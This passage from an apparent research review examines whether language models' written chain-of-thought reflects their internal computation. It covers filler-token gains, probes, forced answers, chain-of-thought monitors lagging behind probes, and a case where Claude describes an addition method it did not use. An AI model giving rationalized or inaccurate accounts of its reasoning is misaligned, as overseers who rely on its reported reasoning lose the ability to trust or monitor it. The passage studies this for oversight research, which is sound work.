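| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
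|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a number to a fact | Mozart's age at death plus 93 | 54% → 72% | – |
| Adding two facts | The atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Finding a letter in a name | The last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solving a system of equations | If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79? | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

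Kimi K2 received easier equations, so the two models' scores in the last row aren't comparable. Dots, numbers and the alphabet worked about equally well, but scrambled sequences helped less. Filler placed before the question did not help, which makes sense if the model uses filler to work on the question, because the model processes that filler before it reaches the question.

Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason in writing, also benefited, including when it produced the filler itself. Writing out 25 numbers raised its accuracy on the equations from 29% to 46%. But another large model, Qwen 3 480B, gained only slightly on the letter task and not at all on addition.

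#### A relay through the filler

Without filler, the answer position in DeepSeek V3 directed up to 16% of its attention to the question. With filler, that share fell to 3 or 4% at the same layer, and 13 to 18% went to the filler instead. The filler positions attended to the question and to one another. Information from the question therefore seems to reach the answer mostly through the filler rather than directly.

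The researchers used the logit lens to see what the filler positions contained. A model's last step turns a top-layer vector into token probabilities, and the logit lens applies that step to vectors from lower layers. If the vector at one of the dots yields a higher probability for "74" than for any other number, the model probably represents tungsten's atomic number there. The method is crude, especially in the early layers, and it can show only what the model's vocabulary can express.

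When DeepSeek V3 added the numbers from two facts, the first number was clearest at the early filler dots and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add the numbers.

#### Moving states from one question to another

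A value can be readable in the activations without affecting the answer. To test for an effect, Brauer and colleagues used activation patching on pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. They ran the model on both and copied the stored states at the filler positions from one run into the other. With 100 dots, the answer matching the copied states rose from about 96th to about 11th place among the possible next tokens. In 13% of cases, the model gave that answer.

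The same method worked for values the model had to calculate. On the equations, the matching answer rose from about 236th to about 15th place, and the model gave it in 6% of cases. The effect also depended on which positions were copied. In one test with two facts and 53 filler positions, the first number was readable at 12 positions. Copying only those 12 had 93% of the effect of copying all 53, while copying the other 41 had little effect.

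The states at the filler positions therefore influence the answer. But complete swaps were uncommon, perhaps because the answer position could still get some information directly from the question.

The researchers also tried to recover the intermediate values without knowing them in advance. They listed the 50 tokens that stood out most in the logit lens across the filler positions, and asked another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which numbers or names the list suggested. When the original model had answered correctly, Sonnet's top two guesses contained the right values 82 to 94% of the time, depending on the model and task. Sonnet got some of these right from clues such as the names of elements. When the researchers replaced the two numbers in DeepSeek's addition lists with random ones, Sonnet still recovered the original numbers 39% of the time, down from 82%.

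### Dots compared with written steps

Brauer and colleagues then compared how DeepSeek V3 solves equations at once, after 25 dots, and with the steps written out. In the table's example, the model has to double 51 to get 102, subtract 21 to get 81, multiply by 3 to get 243, and subtract 79 to get 164. The researchers used the logit lens to track these kinds of values across 500 examples in each condition.

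When the model answered at once, every value in the chain appeared at the answer position, with early values in lower layers and the answer in higher ones. With dots, the values appeared in the same order across layers but were spread over the filler positions. When the model wrote out the steps, each value appeared just before the text stated it. The computation over dots therefore looked more like the one the model used to answer at once than like its written derivation.

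The model's limited depth could explain this, because later values have to appear in higher layers unless the model can write down a result, such as 81, and start again from it.

The comparison is also evidence against the idea that written steps are only filler. In the written steps, the values matched what the text said at each point. If the words only provided room for computation, the values could have spread across the text regardless of its content, as they spread across the dots.

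Some of this match was inevitable, because the logit lens decodes a vector as if it were a prediction of the next token. When the model is about to write "81", the lens will show 81 whether or not the model later uses the written number. The values also did not spread out ahead of the text as they did across the dots, which is more informative, although the lens could miss values that the model holds in another form.

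Brauer and colleagues describe the comparison as a visual summary of one task and don't claim that the model uses different algorithms with dots and with words. The task also limits what the comparison can show about redundant reasoning, because DeepSeek V3 solved only 31% of the equations immediately and so could benefit from using what it wrote. On questions that it can nearly always answer immediately, the later values might appear well before the text reaches them.

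### When filler has no access to the question

Filler can also raise accuracy even when the model doesn't use the filler tokens to work on the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models on four-digit multiplication and on arithmetic problems with five to seven operations. The filler was the numbers from 1 to 100.

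| Model | Gain on arithmetic, in points | Gain on multiplication, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +11.2 | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.7 | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +8.7 | +4.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.6 | +5.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.8 | +7.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| GLM-5 | +1.5 | −3.0 |

The largest reported gain from filler, 30 points for Claude Opus 4.6 on arithmetic, is unreliable. The researchers could not prefill this model's replies, and it wrote out its reasoning about 90% of the time despite instructions not to. They discarded those replies, which probably left the easier problems. In a separate experiment, filler helped Claude Opus 4.5 apply a simple hidden rule without lowering its accuracy on the visible task.

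The researchers also tried 17 kinds of filler, including prime numbers, colors and US states. The results depended on the model, the task and the number of worked examples in the prompt. For Qwen3-235B, the kinds of filler that harmed multiplication most when the prompt had no examples gave the best results when it had five or ten. Lists of animals cut another model's multiplication accuracy from 91% to almost zero, because the model stopped giving short answers. Filler can evidently change how a model behaves as well as how much it can compute.

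Baherwani and colleagues had Qwen3-235B count the variables in short pieces of code, a task on which animal names helped more as filler than Fibonacci numbers. They copied the model's internal states at the animal names into a run with Fibonacci numbers, one layer at a time. In the first 30 or so of the model's 94 layers, this recovered over 90% of the difference in accuracy. Copying states at the lowest layers is close to replacing the words themselves, so the recovery there is less surprising. From layer 70 upwards, copying recovered nothing, which suggests that the model had already extracted the useful information from the filler.

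The states at the animal names also contained more information about the right answer. A probe, which is a small classifier trained on activations, predicted the answer from them with up to 70% accuracy. At the same layer, accuracy was 55% with Fibonacci numbers and 56% without filler. The researchers note that the model may not use all the information a probe can detect.

Multiplication gave a different result. Without worked examples, Qwen3-235B scored 57.3% with no filler and 60.9% with counting as filler. When the researchers blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before them, including the question, accuracy was still 60.7%. Blocking also left the gain intact in another set of runs, where baseline accuracy was about 42%.

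The model could not have worked on the question at positions that had no access to it, so something else must have caused these gains. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may redistribute attention or shift the position of the answer. The transplants in DeepSeek V3 show that filler positions can carry information about the question, but a gain in accuracy alone does not show that they did so in a particular case.

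### How much of the benefit is extra room?

Filler tokens have usually helped much less than real reasoning, except in models trained specifically to use them. The last row in this table comes from a simpler version of the 3SUM puzzle that asks about pairs.

| Test | At once | With filler | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Claude Opus 4.5 (Greenblatt) | 45% | 51% | 91% |
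| Algebra, 175-billion-parameter model (Lanham and colleagues) | 28% | No gain | 43% |
| Pairs puzzle, specially trained small models (Pfau and colleagues) | 79% | 94% | 95% |

On the competition problems, filler closed about an eighth of the gap between answering immediately and reasoning in writing. More filler would probably not have closed the rest, because Opus 4.5 still solved only 50% of the problems after counting to 3,000. On the pairs puzzle, filler closed about nine-tenths of the gap, but the models tested on it had learned from examples of a parallel method.

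If a model has not memorized an answer, getting it right after filler is good evidence that the model can work it out internally, because the filler contains nothing useful to copy. This does not show that the model's ordinary reasoning text is merely filler. Even if a model did as well with dots as with written reasoning, it could still use the content of its reasoning whenever it had some. The model that Lanham and colleagues tested did this when it carried an altered percentage through its calculation to a result that dots could not have led it to.

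Barez and colleagues, by contrast, count gains from filler tokens as indirect evidence that written reasoning does necessary computation. But these gains show only that a model can benefit from extra tokens, not whether the tokens must spell out a derivation or whether a written derivation describes what the model computes.

Filler also affects how researchers should decide whether reasoning was necessary. Suppose a model fails the Tesla question when it answers at once, but gets it right after 300 numbers. A test without filler would suggest that the model needed its sentences about Tesla, but they could be redundant, because the model may have needed only the extra tokens. Most gains from filler are small, so this probably applies to a minority of questions, but it could apply to many of the equations that DeepSeek V3 solved only with dots.

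## Reading the answer from a model's activations before it is written

To find out whether a model has already worked out its answer partway through writing its reasoning, researchers look for the answer in its activations with a probe, or interrupt the model and make it answer. Gains from filler don't show whether this has happened in a particular run.

### How researchers train and test a probe

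Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, use linear probes, the simplest kind, on problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". They run a model on 10,000 of these problems. Each time, they record the vector at one position and one layer, together with the correct value of A. The probe computes a score for each digit from the vector and predicts the digit with the highest score:

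scores = *W* × *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the vector, *W* is a table of weights and *b* is a constant for each digit. Training adjusts *W* and *b* until the predictions match the correct values as often as possible. The researchers then test the probe on 2,000 new problems and train a separate probe for every other position and layer. If a probe does well on the new problems, the activations at that point contain the value of A in a form that weighted sums can extract.

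None of the sums in the test problems appear in the training problems, so the probe can't succeed by memorizing that "2 + 3" goes with 5. More powerful probes need further checks, because they might do part of the task themselves. Boppana and colleagues retrained one of their probes on randomly assigned answers. It scored 28% on four-option questions, close to chance, so the original probe's success came from information in the activations.

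A probe's failure to predict the answer is weaker evidence than a success, because a probe can miss information that is in the activations. Boppana and colleagues found that a linear probe reading one position at a time predicted the final answer of DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, only 32% of the time. A probe that combined all the positions so far reached 88% on the same questions.

### Information that the model may not use

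Even when a probe succeeds, the model may not use what the probe reads. Dalton (2026) gives an example from addition in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. To add 47 and 38 on paper, people add 7 and 8, write 5 and carry 1. Probes could read such carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

If the model uses the carry that the probe reads, changing it from 0 to 1 should change one digit of the answer predictably and leave the other digits unchanged. Dalton first tried steering, which here meant pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found, but this did not control the carry. He then trained a method to find which part of the activations to swap between two problems. In the final version of the model, swapping this part produced exactly the predicted answer in 8 of 64 test pairs (12.5%). Ordinary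 activation patching, at the layer and positions he had selected, did not produce the predicted answer in any pair.

The model may still use carries despite these failures. The information could be spread over many positions or stored in a form that these methods can't change cleanly. But the failures do mean that showing a readable early answer determines the final one requires separate evidence.

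### Forced answers

Researchers can also cut the reasoning off and force the model to answer, as Lanham and colleagues did. This needs no training and shows what the model would answer at that point, but forcing an answer may itself cause the model to compute one. The interruption can also disrupt the model's reasoning. Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers from small versions of DeepSeek-R1 were often less accurate than probes. In two of these models, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, perhaps because the model had to answer in the middle of a calculation.

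### Reasoning Theater

Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B: probes, forced answers and a monitor. The monitor, another language model, read the text so far and had to name the option the reasoning was leading to, or report that it could not tell yet. They instructed it not to solve the question itself.

On MMLU exam questions, which mostly require recall, probes and forced answers were well above chance from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three started with low accuracy and improved more gradually. The study measured the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy grew over the text, with zero meaning that the rates were the same.

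| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast is large for DeepSeek-R1 but less clear for GPT-OSS, whose value on the hard questions is still about half its value on the easy ones. The monitor was also told to prefer no answer to an early guess, which probably widened the gap at the start. Model size also mattered. In a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, probes started near chance on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. This fits the idea that larger models can recall more of these answers immediately.

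The researchers also looked at inflection points, where the model backtracks, reconsiders or reports a sudden realization. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 runs on MMLU, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish. Inflection points were less than half as common in these runs as in the others (0.020 per step against 0.045). The paper's abstract says they occur "almost exclusively" in runs with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but these figures support only a weaker claim.

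Individual inflection points also did not reliably occur near these shifts. For DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as likely in the ten steps after a large shift as at other times, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the inflection point tended to come before the shift. The results also changed considerably with the length of the window. A "wait" in the text is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain during the run, but it does not reliably show when the answer changed.

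Probes can also save computation by stopping the reasoning once a probe's confidence reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 95%, Boppana and colleagues cut DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on MMLU by 68% while keeping 97% of its accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, they cut it by 33% with no loss of accuracy. For GPT-OSS, the savings were 61% on MMLU and 26% on GPQA-Diamond, with slightly larger losses in accuracy.

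### Performative reasoning can be redundant

Boppana and colleagues say they do not use "performative" to accuse models of deception. One of their examples is a history question about the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in one option was over 90% before the reasoning began. DeepSeek-R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through the four options three times.

This reasoning could be rationalized or redundant, and the probe can't distinguish the two because the early and final answers were the same.

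Another example shows the reasoning correcting an early answer. On a Python programming question, the probe initially predicted an option that relied on the rules of Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the model identified the question as being about Python 3 and changed its answer, and the probe's prediction changed too. If the question had been about Python 2, the same careful review would probably have looked performative, because it would have ended with the answer the probe had already predicted.

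On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 lost about 3% of its accuracy when the researchers skipped the text after the probe became confident. Some of that loss may come from the probe misreading the model, but some of the skipped text may have corrected mistakes. Boppana and colleagues note that continuing to reason while confident can make sense if accuracy is all that matters. The model may still rationalize on other questions, but a gap between the probe's and the monitor's results is not evidence that it does.

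### Where the answer settles

Two studies from 2026 made models answer after every sentence of their reasoning to find where the answer settles. Scalena and colleagues looked for the commitment boundary, the sentence that produces the largest rise in the model's confidence. In GPT-OSS-20B's runs on a set of mathematics problems, this rise was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest, so the boundary was usually distinct. The boundary's position depended mainly on the model. Google's Gemma 4 reached it after 13 to 23% of the reasoning, depending on the test, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68%.

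Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, instead look for the last point at which the forced answer changes. Forced answers often flip for a sentence or two and then flip back, so the researchers also calculate smoothed answers, which ignore a change unless it lasts several sentences. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model. All columns except the number of switches use the smoothed answers.

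| Task | Runs in which the answer never changed | Average number of switches, unsmoothed | Average tokens after the last switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a software tool | 99% | 0.2 | 856 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 67% | 3.6 | 867 |
| Writing a search query | 63% | 0.9 | 107 |
| Mathematics with numeric answers | 24% | 7.2 | 1,193 |

Datta and colleagues report that, overall, the answer changed in only 32% of cases and the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. But the 32% figure depends heavily on the mix of tasks, since the answer changed in about three-quarters of the mathematics runs and almost never when the model chose a tool. Smoothing reduces the average number of switches in mathematics from 7.2 to 1.6. The researchers treat the discarded switches as noise, but some could be moments when the model seriously considered another answer.

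Datta and colleagues also include questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, but Scalena and colleagues exclude them. When an answer never changes in Datta's data, the model may therefore have been able to recall it immediately, as on many MMLU questions. The text that follows the answer could be redundant, rationalized or bypassed.

### Text before that point and text after it

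The text written before the answer settles often affects what the answer will be. On the mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B sometimes became confident in an answer (with an average probability of 0.69) and later replaced it, so it did not always defend its early answers. Runs with these temporary answers were more than twice as long as runs that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens against 306). However, Scalena and colleagues kept only runs in which reasoning had clearly improved the answer, so the sample overrepresents successful corrections.

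To compare the text before and after the boundary, they randomly changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics problems. With 20% of the numbers changed, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the changes came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after it. With 50% changed, the figures were 27% and 72%.

This comparison may understate the importance of the later text. When the researchers changed the earlier numbers, they also removed everything after the boundary, so the model couldn't recover the answer from later text. But they left the earlier derivation intact when they changed the later numbers. Even so, changing half the later numbers altered the answer in 28% of runs. The model could evidently still use the later text, although it didn't need it to reach the answer.

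Text late in the reasoning can have ordinary purposes, such as checking the answer. *First Try Matters* (2025) divides reasoning at the first candidate answer in the text, which may come later than when the answer settles internally. The text after that point took up 17 to 48% of the tokens, depending on the test, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5%. Most of it confirmed the existing answer.

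The other purpose is presentation, as when someone makes a clean copy of a rough solution. Scalena and colleagues warn against calling the later text useless, because it may also help the model judge its confidence or answer follow-up questions.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, found a similar pattern across nine models and seven tests. They used the logit lens to track the probability of the correct answer and compared this with whether the answer had appeared in the text. The two matched at 61.9% of steps. They attributed 58% of the mismatches to the model continuing to write after the answer had settled. Replacing the text at such steps barely changed accuracy.

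Li and colleagues call these steps "confabulated", but they use the word only to describe timing. Cox and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean that the model invented facts to support its answer. Li and colleagues also report that the answer never changed during a confabulated step. This is less informative than it sounds, because they classified a step as confabulated only if the signal for the answer barely moved.

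### When the answer forms during the writing

On other tasks, probes do not find the answer early. Kudo and colleagues tested nine models, with 3 to 34 billion parameters, on problems like the one above, in which a model must work out that B is 5 and then that A is 6. Before the written reasoning began, the best probes read A correctly in only 18 to 26% of cases, and B in 29 to 67%. During the reasoning, accuracy rose to 93 to 100% for both. B became readable around the step that calculated it, and A only near the end.

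They then copied activations from a run on one problem into a run on another. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the activations at the later steps of the reasoning often changed the final answer to that of the other problem, while replacing those at the question had little effect. So the model relied on what it had written, which rules out bypassed reasoning here.

Kudo and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is faithful, but their test is narrower than that term suggests. They fixed the surrounding text during the copying, so they could not test whether activations at the question would have shaped what the model wrote, which they explicitly say is outside their scope. The probes' low accuracy before the reasoning is separate evidence that the model had no complete early answer that could have shaped it.

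Some of the problems included a variable C that was not needed for the answer, and probes could read its value in at most 44% of cases. The models seem to calculate mainly what they need, when they need it. If so, a model that could do a sum immediately might still wait to do it until writing the steps.

*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found similar timing when a model had to say whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a list. In a model trained for the task, the probe's accuracy stayed close to chance (50%) until the reasoning had counted the last digit, then jumped to 97%. But on questions that relied on knowledge, probes could detect some information about the final answer from the first few words.

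Xu and colleagues describe this early information as a vague impression rather than a finished plan, because the probe's early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave without reasoning. But their probe reads one position at a time, and the linear probe's poor results on DeepSeek-R1 show that such a probe can miss information spread over several positions. The model may therefore have had a clearer early answer than they could detect.

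These studies broadly agree with *Reasoning Theater* that how early an answer becomes readable depends on the task. Answers that a model can recall tend to be readable early, while those that require several dependent steps tend to become readable late. Kudo and colleagues explain their disagreement with Cox in the same way. Cox could often read the answer before the reasoning began, but mainly on questions that a model could answer from facts or common sense.

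### The word about to be written

Even a successful probe may not be detecting a decision. Suppose a model is comparing elements and about to write "It could be gold, but". For the model to produce the word "gold", its activations must contain information about gold. A probe might detect this information and predict that gold will be the final answer, although the model is about to reject gold.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon tested this in November 2026 on artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. At the position just before the model first named a wrong candidate, they trained one probe to predict the candidate about to appear and another to predict the final answer. They used only cases in which the model had not yet named the right candidate. The figures in brackets are the accuracy expected from guessing.

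| Model | Candidate about to appear | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

In Qwen3.5-4B, the probes read the next candidate almost perfectly but barely beat guessing on the final answer. Sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, a probe read it correctly 18% of the time, which is about chance, and this rose to 86% one token before.

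Han and colleagues tested whether the probe for the final answer was too weak by adding an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. In both models, the probe's accuracy rose above its original level even when the signal was at a tenth of its full strength. The probe could therefore detect that kind of signal, but the models might represent their answers in some other form.

They also replaced the activations from just before the model named one candidate with those from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%. This experiment was exploratory, and the effect on the next word is unsurprising because the activations came from just before a candidate was named. It does show that an intervention can often change which candidate a model mentions next while rarely changing its final answer.

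#### A counterexample

Han and colleagues found the reverse pattern when they tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with a probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. They looked at positions where the model was about to mention an option other than its final answer. At one layer, the probe for the final answer beat a simple baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat its own baseline by 23 points.

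Even before the model had mentioned any option, the probe beat the baseline by 40 points at predicting the final answer. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct answer only 12% of the time, so it was predicting the model's choice, not just the correct answer.

Han and colleagues can't say why the result reversed, because the model, the task, the positions and the probe all differed from the first experiment. They tried to test two models on both tasks with the same method, but the probes for the next candidate did not train properly on the puzzles. They treat this as a failure of the probes rather than as evidence that the information was missing.

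#### Consequences for the earlier claims

The confound does not overturn the main result of *Reasoning Theater*. Its probes could predict many MMLU answers before the reasoning began, when the model was unlikely to be about to name an option. The Qwen3-8B experiment also suggests that such probes can detect more than the next word. But Boppana and colleagues did not test for the next option separately, so a jump in the probe's confidence later in the text could mean either that the model changed its answer or that it was about to discuss another option.

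The logit lens is especially prone to this problem, so at some of the steps where Li and colleagues detected a settled answer, the model may have been about to write it. Signals that appear late have the same weakness. In the arithmetic study, a value typically became readable a few tokens before it appeared in the text, which would also happen if the probe were detecting the next few words. The copying experiment does not depend on the probes, so it still shows that the written steps affected the answer.

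Scalena and colleagues located the commitment boundary with forced answers, so a probe for the next word could not have misled them about its position. But the largest rise in confidence may occur at the sentence where the model writes down the result of its calculation. In that case, the boundary marks the end of a derivation, and the text before it produced the answer.

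## Whether the written steps match the internal ones

Probes and forced answers can show that a model had its answer early, but not how the model reached it. The third step of the argument from "same answer" to "fake reasoning" fails if the written steps can match the internal ones even when the answer doesn't depend on the text. To find out whether this happens, researchers have to compare the steps a model writes with the steps it computes internally.

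### Adding 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of a mismatch. Researchers at the company traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller models, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, and found two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, and the other works out its last digit exactly. The model combines the two results to get 95.

Neither result is enough alone. Since 6 + 9 = 15, the sum must end in 5, but it could be 85, 95 or 105. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the estimate only has to narrow the sum to a range such as 90 to 99. The model doesn't need to carry a 1 from the units to the tens.

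Yet when someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes the method that schools teach, which does carry the 1. This explanation derives 95 correctly but misdescribes what the model did. The two methods share only the step that finds the last digit. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing them internally. If so, the model is writing what people usually write rather than defending its answer.

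Claude gave this explanation after its answer, so it is not a chain of thought and could not have affected the answer. If Claude had written the carrying steps first, it might well have used the 5 and the carried 1 from its own text. The example is a reason to be cautious about what models write before an answer, but it isn't direct evidence about it.

### Swapping Texas for California

In one case from the same research, the internal steps match the obvious written ones. The researchers asked Claude for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. They found features (patterns of activation that researchers have linked to particular concepts) for Dallas being in Texas. The model then connected these to the fact that the capital of Texas is Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

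Suppose Claude had first written that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. Deleting those sentences might not have changed the answer, but they would still have described reasoning that the model can do without writing it down. This would contradict the third step of the argument.

In another example, Claude wrote out its reasoning for a problem that involved the square root of 0.64. Anthropic found features for an intermediate step, the square root of 64, and calls this reasoning faithful. But it doesn't describe a swap like the one for Texas, so the features might not have affected the answer. They might also have been there because Claude was about to write that step.

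The tracing method has limits too. *Circuit Tracing* traces the steps in a "replacement model", which approximates parts of the original network with more readable components. Anthropic warns that the method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it finds may come from the tools rather than the model. A person needs several hours to understand the traced steps for a prompt of a few dozen words. These problems affect the Texas result less, because the swap changed Claude's own answer as the researchers predicted.

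### What a match has to show

To show that written steps match internal ones, an experiment should meet three conditions.

If the written steps match the internal ones, both should include the same intermediate values. For example, if the text gives the atomic number 86 before answering "radon", the activations should represent 86 too. Researchers should look for 86 in a run without written reasoning, or well before the text mentions it, because a model that is about to write "86" will represent that number whether or not it uses it to reach the answer.

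**The written steps must follow an order compatible with the internal ones.** If the model uses 86 to find the element, the text has to give 86 before radon. Steps that don't depend on each other can come in any order. Text has to give the years of Tesla's birth and death one after the other, but it is still accurate if the model recalls both at once. Some internal routes may not meet this condition. In the four-hop questions that Liu and colleagues studied, the answer became readable before the first bridge.

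Changing the internal value should have a predictable effect on the answer. If researchers change 86 to 79, the answer should change from radon to gold. If the change only makes radon less likely, it may have just damaged the computation. Dalton's work on addition shows why this condition is needed. He could read carries from a model's activations, but swapping them rarely changed the sum as predicted. If the model stores a value in several places, researchers may have to change every copy at once.

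A model may compute an answer differently when it has room to write, so a match between its written steps and how it computes the answer without CoT would show what the model can do, but not necessarily what it did while writing. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues that researchers should study internal states by default, but accepts that written reasoning "may sometimes report latent commitments", meaning intermediate results the model has already reached internally.

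### Features shared by direct and reasoned answers

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, looked for overlap between what a model uses to answer directly and what it uses to answer after written reasoning. They tested five open models of 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on school mathematics, logic and two sets of science questions. They included only questions that a model answered the same way with and without reasoning.

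The researchers recorded the model's activations in each run at the position where it gives its answer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks an activation vector into a few features from a list of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. Because they used the same autoencoder for both runs, they could see which features were active in both. On average, 33 to 75% of the features active in the direct answer were also active in the reasoned one, depending on the model and the test. For every model, the overlap was smallest on school mathematics.

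A shared feature may have no effect on the answer, so the researchers removed the shared features from the activations and measured the drop in the answer's probability:

Δ*p* = *P*(answer given the original activations) − *P*(answer given the activations without the shared features)

For Qwen3-8B on the easier science questions, the average drop was 0.94 in the direct run and 0.86 in the reasoned run. On logic questions, the drops were 0.67 and 0.72, respectively. Removing the same number of randomly chosen features that the runs did not share had much less effect. The amount of overlap predicted this drop poorly. When overlap was above the median, an above-median drop was only 8% more likely than usual.

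#### What the ratio of 0.88 compares

In the reasoned run, removing the shared features had on average 0.88 (± 0.11) times the effect of removing all the features active in the direct answer. Both effects come from the reasoned run, so the ratio does not measure how similar that run is to the direct one.

It is also unclear what the ratio measures. A feature that is active only in the direct run contributes nothing in the reasoned run, so under the paper's formula, removing it there should change nothing and the ratio should be exactly 1. Elsewhere, the paper describes the comparison as one with all the features active in the reasoned run, which could explain a ratio below 1.

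A more useful figure for comparing the direct and reasoned runs is the average correlation between their drops, 0.64, which Wang and colleagues call moderately similar.

#### Shared steps or a shared answer

These results show that direct and reasoned answers depend on some of the same features just before the model answers. We would expect this if the reasoning were redundant, but it is weak evidence of redundancy. The model is about to give the same answer in both runs, so the runs would share features that represent the answer however the model had reached it.

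The researchers tried to rule this out for the multiple-choice tests. They identified the features that were active when a model read a single option letter, such as B, and did not remove them. On average, 99.7% of the effect remained. But the features active when a model reads "B" may differ from those active when it is about to write "B". The model may also represent the answer by its content, for example as radon rather than as option B. The researchers did not run this check on the mathematics questions, which have no option letters.

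They also left out features that were active on nearly every question and might reflect only the multiple-choice format. On average, 87% of the effect remained, but only 30% remained for Llama 3.1 8B on logic questions.

Descriptions of the shared features suggest that many of them are not steps in an argument. On a logic question about Chinese folk art, the shared features included one for Chinese names in the Latin alphabet and another for examination-style text. Some of the features that mattered most to the answer had no counterpart in the written reasoning.

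Wang and colleagues interpret a small Δ*p* as a possible sign of post-hoc rationalization, but rationalized reasoning could also produce a large Δ*p*. If a model had settled on gold and then written a defense of it, features for gold could be active in both runs, and removing them would make that answer less likely in both. The measure therefore can't distinguish redundant reasoning from rationalized reasoning.

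### Moving reasoning states into a direct answer

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, used activation patching to test whether states from written reasoning could help a model answer directly. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B 9,120 questions from 25 tasks. For each token of a model's reasoning, they copied the activations at a late layer into the last prompt position of a run in which they had told the model to give only the answer. They then checked whether the model now answered correctly.

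On average, 17% of the reasoning states from Llama and 28% of those from Qwen led to the right answer, but at least 96% of questions had one or more states that did.

On average, copying in a state lowered accuracy from the 46% and 52% that the models scored without a patch. This isn't surprising, because a state from the middle of a sentence mainly has to help the model produce the next word.

The researchers then built a direction for each question. They averaged the states that led to the right answer (*c*⁺) and those that did not (*c*⁻), and combined the two averages:

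direction ∝ *c*⁺ − 0.5*c*⁻

Before the model began its direct answer, they rotated its activation vector at the last position of the prompt to point in this direction, keeping its length the same.

| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Direct prompt after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 69% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52% | 77% | 86% |

After the rotation, the models wrote 19 tokens on average, compared with about 200 to 250 when they reasoned in writing. Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude that most questions have a direction that leads the model to the correct answer, and that written reasoning is not the shortest way to get there.

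#### Could the direction contain the answer?

To find each direction, the researchers needed both the model's written reasoning and the correct answer to the question. Suppose the correct option is B. A state counts as successful if it makes the model answer "B", so the average of the successful states will include whatever makes the model write that letter. Rotating towards this average could produce "B" even if the model had not solved the problem.

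The results on Boolean Expressions, a task with only two possible answers, point this way. Llama answered every question correctly after the rotation, compared with 84% with written reasoning. When the researchers instead rotated towards the average of the unsuccessful states, accuracy fell to 7%. A direction with no information about the answer should give about 50%, so this one seems to have pushed the model towards the wrong answer, although replies with no readable answer also counted as wrong.

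The researchers also averaged the directions for all the questions in a task, which mostly cancels out what is specific to one question, including its answer. Rotating towards the average left overall accuracy at 46% for Llama and 50% for Qwen, about the same as with no rotation. We would expect this if the directions contained answers, but it could also mean that each question needs its own computation. Training a model to predict each direction from the direct prompt alone did not improve accuracy either.

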